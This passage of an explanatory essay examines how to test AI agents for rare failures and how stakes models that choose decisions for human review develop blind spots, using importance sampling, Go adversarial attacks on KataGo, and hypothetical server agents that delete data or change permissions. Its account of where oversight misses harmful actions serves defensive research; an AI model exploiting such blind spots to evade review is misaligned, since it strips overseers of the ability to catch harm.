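A poor proposal can undo this advantage. Suppose that changes to access permissions also make up 1% of tasks and fail just as often, which doubles the true rate to 2 in 100,000. The developers don't suspect this, and their proposal draws a permission change only once in 10,000 tests, so each one has a weight of 0.01/0.0001 = 100. In 100,000 tests they try about ten permission changes, with a 1% chance of seeing one fail. They will therefore estimate about half the true rate in 99 runs out of 100, and nothing in their results will reveal the error. In the remaining run, one failure with a weight of 100 will make the estimate about 50 times too high. The estimate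 is correct on average over many runs, but the developers will probably do only one.

### Approaching failure in stages

Testers who don't know where the failures are can search for them gradually with the *cross-entropy method*. They score each test by how close it came to failure, for example by the smallest distance between two aircraft. After each batch of tests, they select the worst tenth and adjust the proposal to draw similar cases more often. The next batch comes closer to failure, so its worst tenth sets a stricter standard. After enough rounds, the worst tenth consists of real failures, and the testers use the weighted results to estimate how often failures happen.

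*Multilevel splitting* instead keeps the natural distribution and copies promising runs. The tester sets several levels between normal operation and failure. Each time a run reaches a new level, the simulator saves its state and starts several copies from there, each with new random events. The estimated failure rate is the product of the shares of runs that get from each level to the next. If there are six such steps and one run in ten completes each, the failure rate is one in a million, but the tester only has to observe events with a one-in-ten chance. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply a related method to text, periodically moving their sampling budget towards partial answers that look more likely to end in the rare output.

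Both methods can miss failures that happen differently from the ones they approach first. Corso and colleagues tested the cross-entropy method on a controller that balances a pole while random pushes disturb it. The pole falls in about two runs out of 100,000, sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right. With 50,000 runs, random testing's estimate of the failure rate was off by about 100% on average. The cross-entropy method's estimate was off by about 50% and was nearly always too low, at about half the true rate. This may be because the method found falls on only one side, or because its proposal was so broad that many of the failures it produced had very small weights.

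Corso and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to fit proposals in which the pushes depend on how the pole is moving. When the pushes could have any strength, a single such proposal also found falls on only one side and gave an estimate 51% too low. With two proposals, each specialised in one side, and the average estimate was only 4% too low. A pole has two obvious ways to fall, but nobody can say in advance how many ways a server agent can fail, so it is hard to know how many proposals would be enough.

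### Learning from weaker versions of an agent

Uesato and colleagues couldn't easily work in stages because their tests gave only a pass or a fail, and a batch in which every test passes has no worst tenth. They took their examples of failure from earlier versions of the same agent, which had failed much more often during training. They used these records to train a *failure probability predictor*, a neural network that estimates how likely an agent is to fail from a given starting condition. The starting condition is a standing pose for the humanoid and the shape of the track for a second agent, which drives a simulated race car and fails if it hits a wall.

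The network's inputs are the starting condition x and a description θ of the agent, which is mainly how long it has been training. In the simplest case, the true failure probability splits into two factors,

f(x, θ) = g(x) h(θ)

where g measures how difficult the starting condition is and h how weak the agent is. If the earlier agents fail 1,000 times as often as the final one, they provide 1,000 times as many examples for learning g. The final agent's h remains hard to learn, but an error in it does no harm, because multiplying every prediction by the same number doesn't change which starting condition scores highest or the proportions in which the tester draws them. A predictor can be far too pessimistic overall and still direct the tests well. Real failure probabilities don't split this neatly, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge.

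To find a failure, the researchers drew a batch of starting conditions at random, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this with new batches until the agent failed. The table gives the median over five agents of each kind.

| | Race car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
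| Median reduction | 198 times | 3,100 times |

The saving in time was smaller because the researchers had to train the predictor first. Including that training, the search was 27 times faster for the race car and 61 times faster for the humanoid, for which random testing would take about three days.

They also tried repeating the starting conditions that had caused falls during training, most recent first. This took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a fall, far fewer than random testing. But one of the five humanoids had learned to handle all of those conditions and could still fall from others, and finding a fall for it took 220,000 episodes. Testing an agent on past failures it has trained on can therefore make it look safer than it is.

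### Finding one failure and measuring the rate

Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* separates three goals of testing: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure (the aim of adaptive stress testing), and estimating the probability of failure. Finding any failure and estimating the probability of failure call for different sampling. With a perfect predictor, the quickest way to find a failure is to test the riskiest starting condition repeatedly, but this gives no information about failures from any other condition.

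Suppose a humanoid starts off balance in 0.1% of episodes and falls in one in ten of those. It starts in the middle of a turn in 1% of episodes and falls in one in a hundred of those. It never falls otherwise. Each condition contributes one fall per 10,000 episodes, so the overall rate is two per 10,000.

| How the tester draws episodes | Share that start off balance | Falls per 1,000 tests | Tests for a relative error of 10% |
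|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.1% | 0.2 | 500,000 |
| Riskiest condition only | 100% | 100 | never, estimate stays at half the rate |
| In proportion to failure probability | 50% | 55 | 5,400 |
| In proportion to its square root | 24% | 32 | 4,200 |

The square root comes from minimising the variance of the estimate. If f(x) is the chance that the agent fails from starting condition x, the variance of one weighted result is

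Σ_x p(x)² f(x) / q(x) − μ²

Moving some probability from one starting condition to another reduces this until p(x)²f(x)/q(x)² is the same for all of them, which gives

q(x) ∝ p(x) √f(x)

Sampling in proportion to f(x) itself finds more failures but tests the safer conditions too rarely, so the occasional failure there gets a very large weight. If every starting condition has some chance of failing, these weights cancel the advantage, and the tester needs exactly as many tests as with random sampling.

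Uesato and colleagues drew starting conditions at random, kept each one with probability √f(x), and ran the agent only on those. This is practical because running the predictor takes almost no compute compared with running the agent. They then measured how many episodes they needed to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate with 95% confidence. For the race car, their method took 750 episodes and random testing took 11,000, a 14-fold reduction. For the humanoid, the number fell from 510,000 to 15,000, a 34-fold reduction.

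These gains are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because estimating the failure rate requires accounting for all the ways of failing. A factor of three is also a wide margin. If a humanoid falls once in 110,000 episodes, the estimate could be anywhere from once in 37,000 to once in 330,000. Even so, the estimates were accurate enough to help choose among the 50 versions of the humanoid. The version chosen using them was more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would choose.

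The researchers checked the estimates by running five million random episodes with the race car and twenty million with the humanoid. The results closely matched the estimates, which is good evidence that the predictor missed no major class of failures in either case. Developers who use importance sampling because they can't run that many episodes won't be able to make the same check.

### When weaker versions fail differently

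The method assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. This is plausible for a humanoid, since a pose that is awkward for a weak agent is also awkward for a strong one. It may be less true of a server agent. Early versions might often confuse the test database with the live one, while the final version almost never does but sometimes relies on an outdated backup. A predictor trained on the early versions would direct most of the tests at database confusion. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones.

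A predictor trained on weak agents tends to overestimate the chance of failure, so it is less likely to rule out a dangerous condition. The predictor for the humanoid was also designed to predict a higher chance of failure for poses unlike those in the training data.

As a fallback, they suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones. If the random tests find several failures, the tester uses the random estimate. Otherwise, the tester uses the guided one. This takes at most twice as long as random testing alone, but it protects only against failures common enough for random tests to find. If the predictor misses a class of failures that occurs once in ten million episodes, a million random tests have a 90% chance of missing it too, and the tester will then use a guided estimate that leaves out that class.

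The same assumption comes up in newer work on language models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) deals with harmful answers that may appear only after 10,000 or more attempts at the same question. Its method draws answers from a less safe model and weights them to estimate how often the original model would produce harmful ones. According to the paper, the main difficulty is designing an unsafe model that generates the same harmful behaviour as the original.

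### Creating danger in simulated traffic

Uesato and colleagues altered only the starting conditions, but in traffic much of the danger comes from what other drivers do later. A tester can alter their behaviour at every step, in which case the weight of a run is a product over all the steps:

W = Π_k P(u_k | s_k) / q(u_k | s_k)

Here s_k is the traffic situation at step k and u_k is what the surrounding vehicles do. These products quickly become very large or very small. If the proposal doubled the probability of the events at each of 20 steps, the run has a weight of about one millionth. If it halved the probability at each step, the weight is about a million. A few heavily weighted runs can then dominate the estimate.

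One remedy is to limit how far the proposal can depart from natural behaviour at each step. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) does this by setting a minimum for the proposal's probabilities, which bounds the weight at each step. In a small grid world where an agent failed in about 4 of every 1,000 episodes, the method needed 552 episodes to reach a stable estimate, compared with 19,306 for random testing.

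Another approach is to alter as little as possible. The method in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021) changes the behaviour of only one surrounding vehicle, the *principal other vehicle*, and only at critical moments. All other traffic behaves naturally, so it does not affect the weight. This restriction is reasonable because most accidents involve only a few vehicles.

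To choose that vehicle, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, give every manoeuvre u that a nearby vehicle could make a score:

V(u | s) = P(u | s) × P(crash | s, u)

The first factor is the *exposure frequency*, how often human drivers make this manoeuvre in this situation. The second is the *challenge*, the chance that the manoeuvre leads to a crash with the vehicle under test. Liu and colleagues call the product *manoeuvre criticality*. It measures how much another driver's manoeuvre adds to the risk of a crash, whereas criticality in the earlier sense is how much depends on an agent's choice of action. The vehicle whose manoeuvres have the highest total criticality becomes the principal other vehicle.

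For example, a car just ahead in the next lane might have three options:

| Manoeuvre | Exposure frequency | Challenge | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane | 0.989 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Drifts over the line | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 33% |
| Cuts in sharply | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.0002 | 67% |

A simulator that followed the last column exactly would make the car cut in 667 times as often as it naturally does, and weight each cut-in by 0.0015. Drifting is a smaller challenge but happens ten times as often, so it still gets a third of the tests. There is no square root here because the tester controls the random part of the simulation. If the vehicle under test always responds the same way to the same traffic, the other drivers' manoeuvres fully determine whether it crashes.

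### When the surrogate differs from the vehicle

The true challenge of each manoeuvre depends on how the vehicle under test responds, which nobody knows in advance, so testers estimate it with a surrogate. Liu and colleagues use a model of human driving. If the surrogate always avoids a drifting car, drifting gets a challenge of zero, and a simulator that follows the scores exactly will never simulate it at that moment, even if the real vehicle would crash. The overcautious surrogate in the overtaking tests by Yang and colleagues probably caused this kind of omission.

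To address this problem, Liu and colleagues describe sampling from a weighted average of natural driving and the criticality scores, which keeps every natural manoeuvre possible. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulation of a test track. From about 3,500 laps, it estimates 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver.

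The laps also revealed a failure that a model of human driving was unlikely to predict. When another car edged into a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes planned a new path and then got stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in particular positions relative to each other, and the developers have since fixed it. The tests can evidently find some of a vehicle's weaknesses even if the surrogate doesn't share them all.

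However, failures are easy to find in a vehicle that crashes once in 330 miles. A vehicle as safe as a human driver would be a harder test of the method. Liu and colleagues also didn't compare different surrogates or mixtures, so it is unclear how much the mixing helped. They gave Autoware the exact positions of all surrounding objects, bypassing its perception system, so no choice of weights could have revealed a crash caused by failing to see a pedestrian.

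Testers can also correct the surrogate as results come in. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, start with a network that predicts failures of a surrogate agent, then retrain it on the real agent's results after every 5,000 tests. They draw a share ε of the tests at random and the rest from cases that the network flags, meaning those it gives a failure probability above some threshold, usually 50%. If s is the natural share of flagged cases, the weights are

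W = 1 / (ε + (1 − ε)/s) for flagged cases

W = 1/ε for all others

With ε at 20%, no weight can exceed 5, so an unexpected failure can't distort the estimate as badly as the permission change with its weight of 100. Failures outside the flagged cases still take a long time to find. Only a fifth of the tests are random, so the tester finds these failures a fifth as fast as with random testing alone.

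The experiments, published in December 2025, used three simulated tasks, none involving vehicles. Three agents chase a prey, agents try to reach landmarks without colliding, and a two-legged robot walks over rough terrain. Average precision measured how well the network ranked the real agent's failures, with a score of 1 meaning that every failure ranked above every success. After 150,000 tests with ε at 20%, average precision had risen from 0.081 to 0.156 for the chase (up 93%), from 0.119 to 0.592 for the landmarks (up 397%), and from 0.182 to 0.267 for the walker (up 47%). The scores for the chase and the walker are still low.

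The random share mattered a great deal. The next table gives the percentage of the agent's failures that the network flagged at the 50% threshold.

| Task | Before retraining | ε = 0 | ε = 20% | ε = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chase | 56% | 10% | 24% | 42% |
| Landmarks | 37% | 40% | 51% | 67% |
| Walker | 41% | 4% | 27% | 45% |

Without random tests, the network learned only from cases it had flagged, and in two of the three tasks it ended up missing at least 90% of the failures. Its flags became more accurate, however. In the chase, 35% of flagged cases were real failures, up from 6%. Someone who looked only at the flagged cases would have seen a steadily improving network. Coverage fell partly because the network assigned fewer high probabilities. Its overall ranking still improved a little, so a lower threshold would recover some of the missed failures. But even with ε at 20%, the setting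 the researchers recommend for this method, the network flagged fewer failures in the chase and the walking task than it had before retraining.

Retraining a whole network works less well when only a few thousand tests can be run, so Yang and colleagues combine three existing predictors and adjust only the weight given to each. After 10,000 tests, this method's average precision on the landmark task was 0.541, compared with 0.213 for retraining. The gains on the other two tasks were smaller.

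Importance weights helped here too, because the test results come mostly from flagged cases and would otherwise distort the fit. One of the three predictors came from the agent under test, so ideally it would get all the emphasis. After 150,000 tests with ε at 5%, it had 93% to 100% of the emphasis with importance weights and 45% to 59% without them. The experiment shows that the method can pick out a good predictor among those it is given. Yang and colleagues note that at least one predictor, or a combination of them, must work well.

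## How errors in a stakes estimate become blind spots

When Yang and colleagues let a network choose all its own tests, its flags became more accurate, but it missed at least 90% of the failures in two of three tasks. A stakes model that chooses which decisions people review can deteriorate in the same way. Counting its mistakes doesn't reveal this, because the count doesn't show whether they are spread across every kind of decision or concentrated in one kind.

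Suppose a server agent makes five kinds of dangerous decision, each once a week, and two stakes models each flag 80% of them for review. The first model catches each kind four times out of five, so reviewers see a harmful permission change in most weeks and learn what one looks like. The second catches four of the kinds every time but always misses the fifth, harmful permission changes. A test that counts misses gives both models the same score. The first model has random error, or *noise*. The second has a *blind spot*, a class of consequential decisions that it systematically scores low, so that reviewers never see them and ordinary feedback does not reveal them.

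### The cost of noise

A simple model gives a sense of how much noise matters. Let the natural logarithm of a decision's stakes follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The stakes score is this logarithm plus independent normal noise with standard deviation τ, and reviewers check the share q of decisions with the highest scores. The share of total stakes that they review is

Φ(ρσ − z), with ρ = σ/√(σ² + τ²)

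Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, z is the value it exceeds with probability q, and ρ is the correlation between the score and the true log-stakes.

This follows from weighting each decision by its stakes. The weighting raises the mean of normally distributed log-stakes by σ² without changing the distribution's shape. The mean score also rises by σ², which is ρσ standard deviations of the score. The review cut-off stays z standard deviations above the unweighted mean score, so the decisions above it carry a share Φ(ρσ − z) of the total stakes.

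With σ = 3, a decision one standard deviation above the median has about 20 times the median stakes, and the top 1% of decisions hold 75% of the total. With τ = 3, a typical score is too high or too low by a factor of 20. The last column of the table keeps this noise and adds a blind spot, which is a class of decisions that makes up 1% of the total number and holds a fifth of the total stakes, but always scores below everything else.

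| Share of decisions reviewed | Stakes reviewed, perfect score | With noise | With noise and a blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75% | 42% | 34% |
| 10% | 96% | 80% | 64% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 98% | 79% |
| 99% | 100% | 100% | 80% |

Even the worst of these scores is far better than choosing at random, which would cover 1% of the stakes with a 1% review budget. At that budget, noise reduces coverage by 33 percentage points, compared with 8 for the blind spot. A developer who wants to prevent as much harm as possible this week should probably work on the noise first.

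More reviews or more scores can also reduce the loss from noise. Reviewing 7.4% of decisions instead of 1% brings the share of stakes back to 75%. Averaging nine scores with independent noise cuts τ from 3 to 1, which raises the share to 70% without more reviews. Neither remedy fixes the blind spot, because averaging nine scores that all put permission changes at the bottom leaves them there, and a larger budget reaches them only after reviewers have looked at everything else.

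Noise gives every kind of decision some chance of review, so people can find out about each kind. In the example, a decision three standard deviations above the median has about 8,000 times the median stakes, and its noisy score puts it in the top 1% about 39% of the time. Reviewers would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one of ten such decisions. If the model also underrated that whole class by a factor of 1,000, they would see only about one in 210. Whether that counts as a blind spot depends on how much harm 210 unreviewed decisions can do.

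### A small error bar on a wrong estimate

The permission-change example showed that importance sampling can underestimate risk without any sign of a problem in the results. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a system with two ways to fail, and *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) gives a fuller version.

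The only input is a number X from a standard normal distribution. It could be a gust of wind hitting an aircraft, positive from the left and negative from the right. The system fails if X is at least γ or at most −kγ, where k is between 0 and 3. The tester knows only about the failures on the positive side, so the proposal distribution is a normal distribution centred on γ, also with a standard deviation of 1. Each draw x gets the weight

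p(x)/q(x) = exp(−γx + γ²/2)

Take γ = 4 and k = 0.9, so that the system fails at 4 or above and at −3.6 or below.

| | 4 or above | −3.6 or below | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.000032 | 0.000159 | 0.000191 |
| Failures expected in 10,000 random draws | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Failures expected in 10,000 draws around 4 | 5,000 | about 10⁻¹⁰ | 5,000 |

The tester will report a failure probability of about 0.000032, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 4%. The true probability is six times higher. The results look normal because half the draws are failures and the estimate hardly changes from one run to the next. Taking more draws from the same proposal doesn't help, because the tester would need about 47 trillion for an even chance of seeing one failure on the other side. With 10,000 ordinary random draws, the chance of seeing one would be 80%.

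The estimate is still unbiased, but only because of outcomes so rare that nobody will ever see them. A draw at −3.6 would have a weight of about five billion, so a single one among 10,000 draws would raise the estimated "probability" to over 500,000. The estimate's standard deviation over all possible runs is about 24, but the standard error that the tester calculates from the observed draws is about 0.0000007.

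Arief and colleagues show that this gap widens as failures become rarer. As γ grows, the true relative error grows exponentially. But with any practical number of draws, the estimate almost certainly settles near the probability of the known failures, and the calculated error grows only slowly. They warn that the cross-entropy method and multilevel splitting carry the same risk.

Uesato and colleagues seem to argue the opposite. They took the efficiency of their estimates as evidence that their tests covered all the ways of failing, since vastly undersampled failures would have large weights and make the variance "explode". That is correct for the true variance, but a tester can observe the increase only if some of those failures turn up in the sample. Elsewhere in the paper, they acknowledge that underrating a class of starting conditions would often make an estimate from limited samples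 too low.

Their conclusion is still well supported, because their brute-force check measured the true failure rate to within about 5% for the race car and 20% for the humanoid. Their main criterion accepted estimates that were off by up to a factor of three, so an estimate that left out half the failures could have passed, but they report that the results did not depend much on the margin.

If reviewers check only the highest-scored decisions, low-scored decisions have no chance of review. An estimate of total harm based on the reviewed decisions is then not right on average.

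### The case for relying on the score

Someone might still argue that a good stakes model makes these problems unlikely. On this view, reviewing the highest-scored decisions catches most of the harm, and if reviewers find little, there is little to find. The argument needs four premises:

- The model scores most consequential decisions above the cut-off for review.
- Its errors are independent of the agent's errors.
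- Its errors appear in the data that people collect.
- Future decisions resemble past ones.

The published results only partly support the premise about the cut-off. Anthropic's classifier caught 83% of the real cases of overstepping, but the probe for high-stakes conversations caught only 43% at a strict threshold.

These percentages are also shares of cases, although the argument is about harm. In the example with σ = 3, the highest-stakes 1 in 10,000 decisions together account for 24% of the total stakes. A test set of 1,000 random decisions has less than a 10% chance of containing one of these, so a model could rank the whole test set perfectly and still rank all of these high-stakes decisions at the bottom. A developer can add disasters to the test set, but only of kinds that somebody has already thought of.

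### Confident errors at Go

A very capable system may still not have learned about every important kind of situation. Researchers have tested this with programs that play the board game Go far better than any person. In Go, players take turns placing stones and capture an opponent's group by surrounding it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, includes a value network that estimates the chance of winning from a given position. This network is a learned version of the value function V(s).

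Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. This adversary loses to human amateurs, yet it won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo was examining 4,096 positions per move, more than KataGo needs to outplay the best humans. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring.

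For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's value network estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture, when it was too late to save the ring. Looking further ahead reduced the problem, but the adversary still won 36 of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

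Wang and colleagues tested how well KataGo plays and didn't use its values to select positions for review. Criticality is a difference between values, so if nearly every sensible move appears to lead to victory, the choice among them appears not to matter. A score built on these values would probably have directed reviewers away from the moves that lost the game. A human reviewer could have been very useful there, because amateurs can easily learn to defend against the attack.

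This result may not apply to ordinary errors, because the adversary searched for the weakness using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training, and ordinary opponents rarely produce such rings. The experiment shows that a blind spot can survive in an extremely strong system, but not how often one causes trouble in normal use.

Value networks can also make similar errors without an adversary. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes a book problem in which Black has to save a group. The solution uses a rare pattern in which a player lets the opponent capture several stones and then captures stones in return. In one position, the network gave White a value of 0.99, although Black can save the group. The paper suggests that such patterns may be too uncommon in the training data.

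Professionals and other players had used KataGo since 2019 without bringing the ring attack to public attention, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them. In the forum discussion *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, KataGo's developer, lightvector, dates the first discovery of the underlying problem to about 2020 or 2021. Even experts who know that a network misjudges some positions may not know how much harm this can do until somebody deliberately produces those positions.

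### Errors shared with the agent

A stakes model is most useful when it flags the decisions that the agent gets wrong. If the same situations cause errors in both the stakes model and the agent, multiplying their error rates underestimates how often both fail, as with Anthropic's classifier and its human testers.

A folder called "old copies" might hold the only copy of a company's accounts. The agent deletes it because of the name, and the stakes model gives the deletion a low score for the same reason. Suppose 5% of consequential decisions look low-stakes in this way.

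| Consequential decisions | Share | Agent wrong | Stakes model misses | Wrong and missed, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 0.1% | 5% | 0.5 |
| Misleading | 5% | 10% | 90% | 45 |
| All | 100% | 0.6% | 9% | 45.5 |

Multiplying the two overall rates would predict that about 5.5 in every 10,000 decisions are harmful and escape review. The real number is eight times higher because the model misses 76% of the consequential decisions that the agent gets wrong, compared with 9% of consequential decisions overall.

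Several of the scores described earlier are likely to share errors with the agent because they are computed from its own network. The quick criticality estimate tested by Grushin and colleagues is one example, and the network it came from underrated some important situations in Pong. The probes for high-stakes conversations use the activations of the model they monitor. If that model represents a dangerous request as harmless, the mistake is already in the probe's input.

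A separately developed stakes model may help less than expected. With no further training, the adversary trained on KataGo also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the adversary is weak enough for amateurs to beat. People have since used the ring attack against both programs, and against FineArt and Sai. A second Go program would therefore be a poor check on KataGo's confidence in these positions.

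Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested one explanation for the shared weakness. KataGo's network is *convolutional*, meaning that it builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested that this makes large rings hard to recognise. The researchers trained a vision transformer, which has a different design, entirely on its own games. It reached the level of top human players but still lost to the ring attack. They suspect that the common cause is self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never have a reason to explore such positions.

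Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when the models came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models used as judges favour models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models improve.

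Answering test questions differs from estimating stakes, so these figures don't measure how often a particular agent and its stakes model will fail together. But they do make it a poor default to assume that the two fail independently. To measure the overlap, a developer has to estimate the stakes model's miss rate on decisions that the agent got wrong, which takes many more examples of failure than measuring its overall miss rate.

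### Errors missing from the data

Review determines which outcomes people observe. This makes it difficult for developers to find a model's mistakes by looking at what happened afterward, as they usually expect to do. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) call this *the selective labels problem*. In bail decisions, a standard example, a court can see whether a released defendant returns for trial but not whether a jailed defendant would have returned. Records of past cases therefore provide little evidence about the people whom judges chose to jail.

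A stakes model has no labels for decisions that nobody reviewed. If five dangerous decisions occur every week, each of a different kind, and the model catches four but always misses the harmful permission change, then after a year reviewers will have found 208 dangerous decisions. The model scored all 208 highly, so its recorded detection rate is 100%. Its true rate is 80%, because it also missed 52 dangerous decisions, which the recorded rate leaves out because nobody knows they were dangerous.

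Retraining on these records can make the estimate worse. Developers need examples of harmless decisions as well as harmful ones, and the easiest source of harmless examples is decisions that drew no complaint. If developers use those, the 52 harmful permission changes enter the training data labelled as harmless. The new model will then rate permission changes as harmless with more confidence than the old one did.

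If the agent wipes a live database, people will notice even if the estimated stakes were low, and they can add the case to the training data. This protects against harms that are obvious, quick and survivable the first time. It gives no protection against a first error that ruins the company, and little against harms that stay hidden, such as an outsider reading confidential files. It also works poorly when the damage comes long after the decision. If a company loses its data six weeks after the agent shortened the backup period, it may record a hardware failure and leave the change of settings labelled as harmless.

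### Feedback between scores and reviews

Missing labels do more damage when the results of one round of reviews determine what gets reviewed next. Suppose that an agent makes 10,000 network changes and 10,000 permission changes every week, and one in 1,000 of each is harmful. By chance, the records start with six harmful network changes and four harmful permission changes. Reviewers can check 5,000 changes a week, and they check only the kind with more recorded harmful changes.

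Reviewers will check network changes and find about five harmful ones a week. After ten weeks, the records will contain about 56 harmful network changes and still four harmful permission changes. Network changes will then look 14 times as dangerous as permission changes, although the two kinds are equally dangerous. Every review will have been accurate, but the totals will mostly reflect which changes people checked.

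Researchers have studied this most closely in predictive policing, where software uses records of past crime to decide where to send officers. Officers record more crime in the places they patrol, which can lead the software to send them back. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) proved that in a mathematical model of such a system, police can keep returning to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rates. Including crimes reported by residents in the data weakens the loop but doesn't eliminate it.

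Customer complaints and outage reports could serve the same purpose for a software agent as residents' reports. They would help most with harms that customers notice and can trace to the agent. For other harms, developers can't assume that more data will correct a bad initial estimate. In the example, another year of reviews would add about 260 harmful network changes to the records and no permission changes.

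Reviewers who divided their time in proportion to past findings would avoid the all-or-nothing outcome. They would spend 60% of their time on network changes and 40% on permission changes, and find harm in about the same proportions. But these findings would also appear to confirm the original difference, so the division of time would not tend to return to the correct 50% each.

### Future decisions and known failures

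The obvious remedy for a known blind spot is to train the model on examples of it, which works if later cases resemble those examples closely enough. The attempts to repair Go programs are a good test of this remedy, because researchers had plenty of examples and could check each repair by training a new adversary against it.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using positions with rings to start 0.08% of the program's training games. The original adversary's results steadily declined, and by May 2023 it won none of 50 games against a KataGo that examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the updated program. Using a slightly different version of the same attack, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against a KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move.

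Tseng and colleagues tried a more thorough repair. They trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds, with 18% of the defender's games played against the latest attacker. The final defender could beat all the earlier attackers but not the last one. The table compares this repair with KataGo's own and with the vision transformer.

| Program | Games lost to an existing attack | Games lost to a new or adapted attack |
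|---|---|---|
| KataGo with ring positions added to training | 0% | 47% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | a few percent | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% |

The programs generally searched more deeply in the games in the last column, which should have made them harder to beat. All the attacks in the table use rings, which differ in their size, their position and the stones inside them. People find these differences subtle and can defend against one version about as easily as another, but the networks did not carry over what they had learned from one version to the next.

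The repairs did help. Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker from an early starting point, using less than 5% of the computing power spent on the nine-round defender. It won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when the defender examined 4,096. They also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power, so training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. Building that collection is difficult because finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them.

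Changing the network's design may also help. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined convolutional layers with transformer layers, which can directly connect distant parts of the board. On 24 games from the original ring attack, this reduced the attack's chance of success from 70% to 24%. The improvement is substantial, but earlier repairs also looked best when tested against an existing attack.

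These results suggest caution in interpreting a successful repair to a stakes model. Suppose a developer learns that the model underrates permission changes, retrains it on several hundred examples, and finds that it now scores all of them highly. The model may still give a low score to a script that changes permissions by editing a configuration file. The high scores are good evidence about permission changes that resemble the examples, but much weaker evidence about others. Normally no opponent is searching for the remaining gaps, so the model may encounter them less often, but its developer will also have fewer chances to discover them.

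Successful oversight also concentrates the remaining harm in blind spots. Suppose an agent causes 100 units of harm a year, 80 through decisions that the stakes model rates as high-stakes and 20 through decisions in a blind spot. Each quarter, developers use the reviews to retrain the agent, which halves the harm from the kinds of decisions that reviewers see. After a year, those kinds cause 5 units of harm a year and the blind spot still causes 20. Recorded harm has fallen by 94%, but actual harm has fallen by 75%. The blind spot now accounts for four-fifths of the remaining harm, even though the stakes model is no worse than at the start.

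## Random checks, mixed sampling and one-sided bounds

A blind spot can last for years because reviewers never see the decisions in it. One remedy is to use some reviews for *random checks* of decisions picked by chance, regardless of their stakes scores. Random tests helped in the experiments by Yang and colleagues, but in a live system random checks take reviewers away from the decisions that look most dangerous.

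### What a clean record rules out

Suppose reviewers check n randomly chosen low-scored decisions and find no harmful ones. If a share p of such decisions were harmful, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, as in the earlier calculation for random testing. The 95% upper bound on p is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*.

Suppose a firm gives 500 of its 10,000 weekly reviews to random checks. After a year, reviewers have made 26,000 random checks and found nothing harmful. The upper bound on the rate of harmful decisions is then 3/26,000, or about 1,150 a week among ten million decisions. If the agent makes only five harmful decisions a week, random checks will take an average of 4,000 weeks, or 77 years, to find the first.

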